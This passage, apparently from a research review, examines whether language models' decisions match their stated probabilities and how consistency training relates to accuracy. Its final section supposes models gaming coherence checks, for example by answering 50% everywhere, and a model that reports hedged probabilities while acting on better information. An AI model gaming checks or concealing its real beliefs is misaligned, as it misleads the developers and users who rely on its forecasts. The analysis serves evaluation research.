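The tasks also differ because betting involves a price and medical diagnosis doesn't. To bet well, a model has to compare its own probability with the market price. If it gives expensive wheat a probability of 0.22 and the market price is 0.10, it should bet on expensive wheat, even though it thinks cheap wheat is more likely. A model that bets on whichever outcome it considers more likely will choose the wrong side, a mistake that can't arise in diagnosis. Pal and colleagues had first checked that models could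 bet sensibly on a fair coin that the market priced at 25% or 75%, and all but one chose the right side every time. But the check couldn't detect a habit of betting on the more likely outcome, because the two sides of a fair coin are equally likely. It is unknown whether this habit explains the results.

The third difference, and perhaps the most important, is in what the studies measured. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best one for the model's stated probability. Yamin and colleagues asked only whether some set of preferences could explain the decisions, and Smolin and Wilder's main analysis lets each prompt have its own threshold. If a model always acts above 60% when its instructions set the threshold at 33%, its decisions are perfectly predictable from its probabilities, but many of them are wrong.

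How closely a model's actions match its beliefs also depends on how belief is measured. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, confidence estimated from repeated answers matched the models' actions best, with an average consistency score of 0.61, compared with 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for stated confidence. The comparison is rough because not every method was used with every model. Still, someone confronting a model quotes its stated confidence, which had the lowest score. Pal and colleagues think it plausible that both the measurements and the models are at fault.

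For a strong current model and a simple yes-or-no decision, the probability the model states is likely a good guide to what it will do. For a small model, or a decision that involves odds and prices, it is safer to ask for the decision as well.

### Training models to act on their beliefs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tried to make the link between belief and action permanent. They worked with six small models, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters, and cases drawn from 20 public datasets. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses and may drop out. The model first estimates the probability of this five times, with no decision in view. In a fresh conversation it learns that unnecessary support costs 100 and that failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, and it has to state a probability and choose. The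 threshold for acting is

100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091

so it should offer support even if it thinks the student will probably stay.

Before training, when the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Their probabilities also moved by about 0.16 to 0.24 when the costs appeared, after allowing for random variation, even though the costs give no information about the student.

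The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the decisions those probabilities implied. They left some subjects and some ways of describing the costs out of the training. The improvement in decisions carried over well to new subjects, where five of the six models had error rates within three percentage points of their rates on familiar subjects. It carried over less well to new ways of describing the costs, where 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. The training also reduced unwanted shifts in the stated probability. New descriptions barely affected this improvement, but the shifts were two to three times as large on new subjects as on familiar ones, though still smaller than before training.

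Fine-tuning wasn't always necessary. Three of the larger models had error rates of only 5% to 8% without training when prompted to work through the costs in writing. Training on written calculations cut the error rate below 2% for familiar descriptions, but for unfamiliar types of payoff, three of the models did worse after that training than with the prompt alone.

Another version replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. A model should then give its probability, name what is missing and decline to decide. Untrained models identified the situation correctly 11% to 43% of the time when they answered directly, and trained ones did so 85% to 99.7% of the time. The training examples named the missing item, so these results don't show that the models would notice a missing premise in a derivation about wheat.

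None of this training used the actual outcomes, so a model that is badly wrong about which students drop out learns to act consistently with its mistaken beliefs. The training also didn't teach the rules of probability, so a trained model could still give the four contradictory wheat judgments and then act on whichever one the question prompted.

Other researchers have trained on those rules directly. Andrews reviews several attempts, including one in which fine-tuning on demonstrations of Bayesian reasoning improved performance on tasks outside the training. Andrews also proposes a penalty that grows with the size of the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the profit from the best Dutch book as the training signal. That profit can be calculated exactly, while a learned reward model only estimates how good an answer is. Training of this kind would change the forecasting model itself,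 whereas Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuned reconciler and the older ArbitrageForecaster only repair forecasts afterwards and leave the model as likely to contradict itself as before.

### When should greater coherence bring greater accuracy?

In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) prove that under certain conditions a model gets better by becoming more consistent. Their method replaces the model with the nearest one that treats alike any questions that should get the same answer, such as two wordings of one question. If a perfect model would also treat them alike and is among the models the method can choose from, the replacement is at least as close to the perfect model as the original was.

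For example, suppose a model gives one wording a probability of 0.50 and the other 0.60. If both wordings have the same right answer, moving both probabilities to 0.55 reduces the total squared error whatever that answer is, as in Predd and colleagues' theorem.

Mohri and colleagues also cover questions that aren't quite equivalent, for example because one deadline is a few months later than the other. In this example, their condition guarantees an improvement if the right answers differ by less than half the 0.10 gap between the model's answers. If the right answers are 0.54 and 0.56, moving both of the model's answers to 0.55 cuts the total squared error from 0.0032 to 0.0002. If they are 0.52 and 0.58, the same change raises the error from 0.0008 to 0.0018, because the model was mostly right to distinguish between the two questions.

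The guarantee is weaker in practice. A developer can find the nearest consistent model only approximately, from a sample of questions, so the proof needs extra allowances for error. The proof also assumes that a blend of any two permitted models is permitted, which isn't generally true of neural networks. An improvement by one measure of distance may not be an improvement by another.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses "coherence" in a different sense. A set of answers is coherent if the answers predict one another well according to a pretrained model, which is trained to predict text. In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide evenly between mustard and other sauces for burgers, and between ketchup and other sauces for fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular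 than mayonnaise, at 35%. But only 17.5% of people choose that combination, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers.

Qiu and colleagues prove that favouring answers of this kind gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and that the bound is highest when the pretrained model is as close as possible to the process that produces the true answers. They add that a method with the best worst-case bound can still be less accurate than others on typical problems, and that they haven't run the comparison.

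The researchers also tried the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. It answered 100 school maths problems, then repeatedly answered them again, using its current answers to other problems as examples. After 40 rounds, its accuracy had risen from 24.9% to 35.6% without it being told which answers were right. On separate problems, its accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% on the same benchmark with a different set-up, so the procedure may have drawn out ability the model already had.

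Put together, the two theories suggest that more coherence should bring more accuracy under these conditions:

- The relations that the answers must satisfy really hold. Two questions with different deadlines shouldn't be forced to agree.
- The new answers stay as close to the old ones as those relations allow. When GPT-5.1 chose its own coherent forecasts, they satisfied every rule and scored worse.
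- The old answers, or the pretrained model behind them, already contain information about the truth.
- Accuracy means the total error over all the related answers. Any single answer can still get worse.

Most conversations about wheat would meet the first condition, since the law of total probability always holds. The second and third depend on the model. The fourth is a problem for the trader who cares only about the price.

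### Passing coherence tests without knowing more

An obvious objection to training or grading models on coherence is that a model could learn to be consistent but useless. The simplest way to do this is to answer 50% to every question, which satisfies seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use. This strategy would also do well on the measures in the study of student dropouts, because the model would never change its belief when the costs appear and would only have to learn which cost is larger.

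Qiu and colleagues saw something like this in early runs. When each new answer depended only on the model's other current answers, the process sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of answers, which they suspect were highly coherent but poor. To prevent this, they drew half of the new answers from the original model's starting point. Even so, accuracy often peaked around the middle of a run and then declined. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% accuracy, ten points above the last round, but picking the best round requires knowing the right answers.

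They also discuss the worry that a model might settle on a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has been trained on so much text contradicting the theory that it would assign such answers a low probability. This is reasonable for fringe beliefs but less reassuring for mistakes that most of the training text repeats. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the pretrained model's knowledge is enough to single out the truth.

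Varying the checks makes it harder to pass by answering 50% to everything. That strategy fails when a question has three exclusive outcomes, because the probabilities add up to 150%. It also fails the check that P(A) × P(B|A) equals the probability of both events, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. It fails three of the ten checks in total, and in Paleka and colleagues' data on news questions, those three correlated best with accuracy. Checks that this strategy passes seem to be poor signs of knowledge.

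But a model could pass every coherence check without using any information about the subject. A slightly more sophisticated model could give every basic outcome the same probability and add those probabilities correctly. For wheat, it would give 0.25 to each of the four combinations of ban and price, and therefore 0.50 to the ban, to the high price, and to the high price if there is a ban. These probabilities use no information about wheat, but nobody could make a Dutch book against them.

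Rewarding accuracy closes this gap wherever outcomes are available. *Proper scoring rules*, which include the Brier score, are designed so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last part doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice is p = q. For an event with a 90% chance, a forecaster who says 90% expects a score of 0.09, and one who says 50% gets 0.25. Even so, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training hard on a stand-in for developers' real goal can damage that goal.

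Training for accuracy can also improve coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning on forecasting questions to turn Qwen3-8B into a model called OpenForecaster-8B. On Paleka and colleagues' checks, the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies in the model's forecasts fell by 15% overall, including 75% on the limits for the probability of "A and B" and 67% on nested events. A second measure of inconsistency improved by only 4%, and the model got worse on complements. The result on complements may be less bad than it sounds, because a model that gives both an event and its complement about 50% passes that check, and one that stops hedging this way has more room to contradict itself.

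Coherence training is most attractive for questions about the distant future, where there are no outcomes to reward, but that is also where it is hardest to ensure the model is honest. A developer could reward accuracy on questions that have already resolved and coherence on the rest, and hope that the model doesn't learn to treat the two groups differently. Yamin and colleagues' decision test offers a partial safeguard on questions that do resolve. If a model has learned to say 50% while still acting on better information, its decisions will predict outcomes better than its stated probabilities do.
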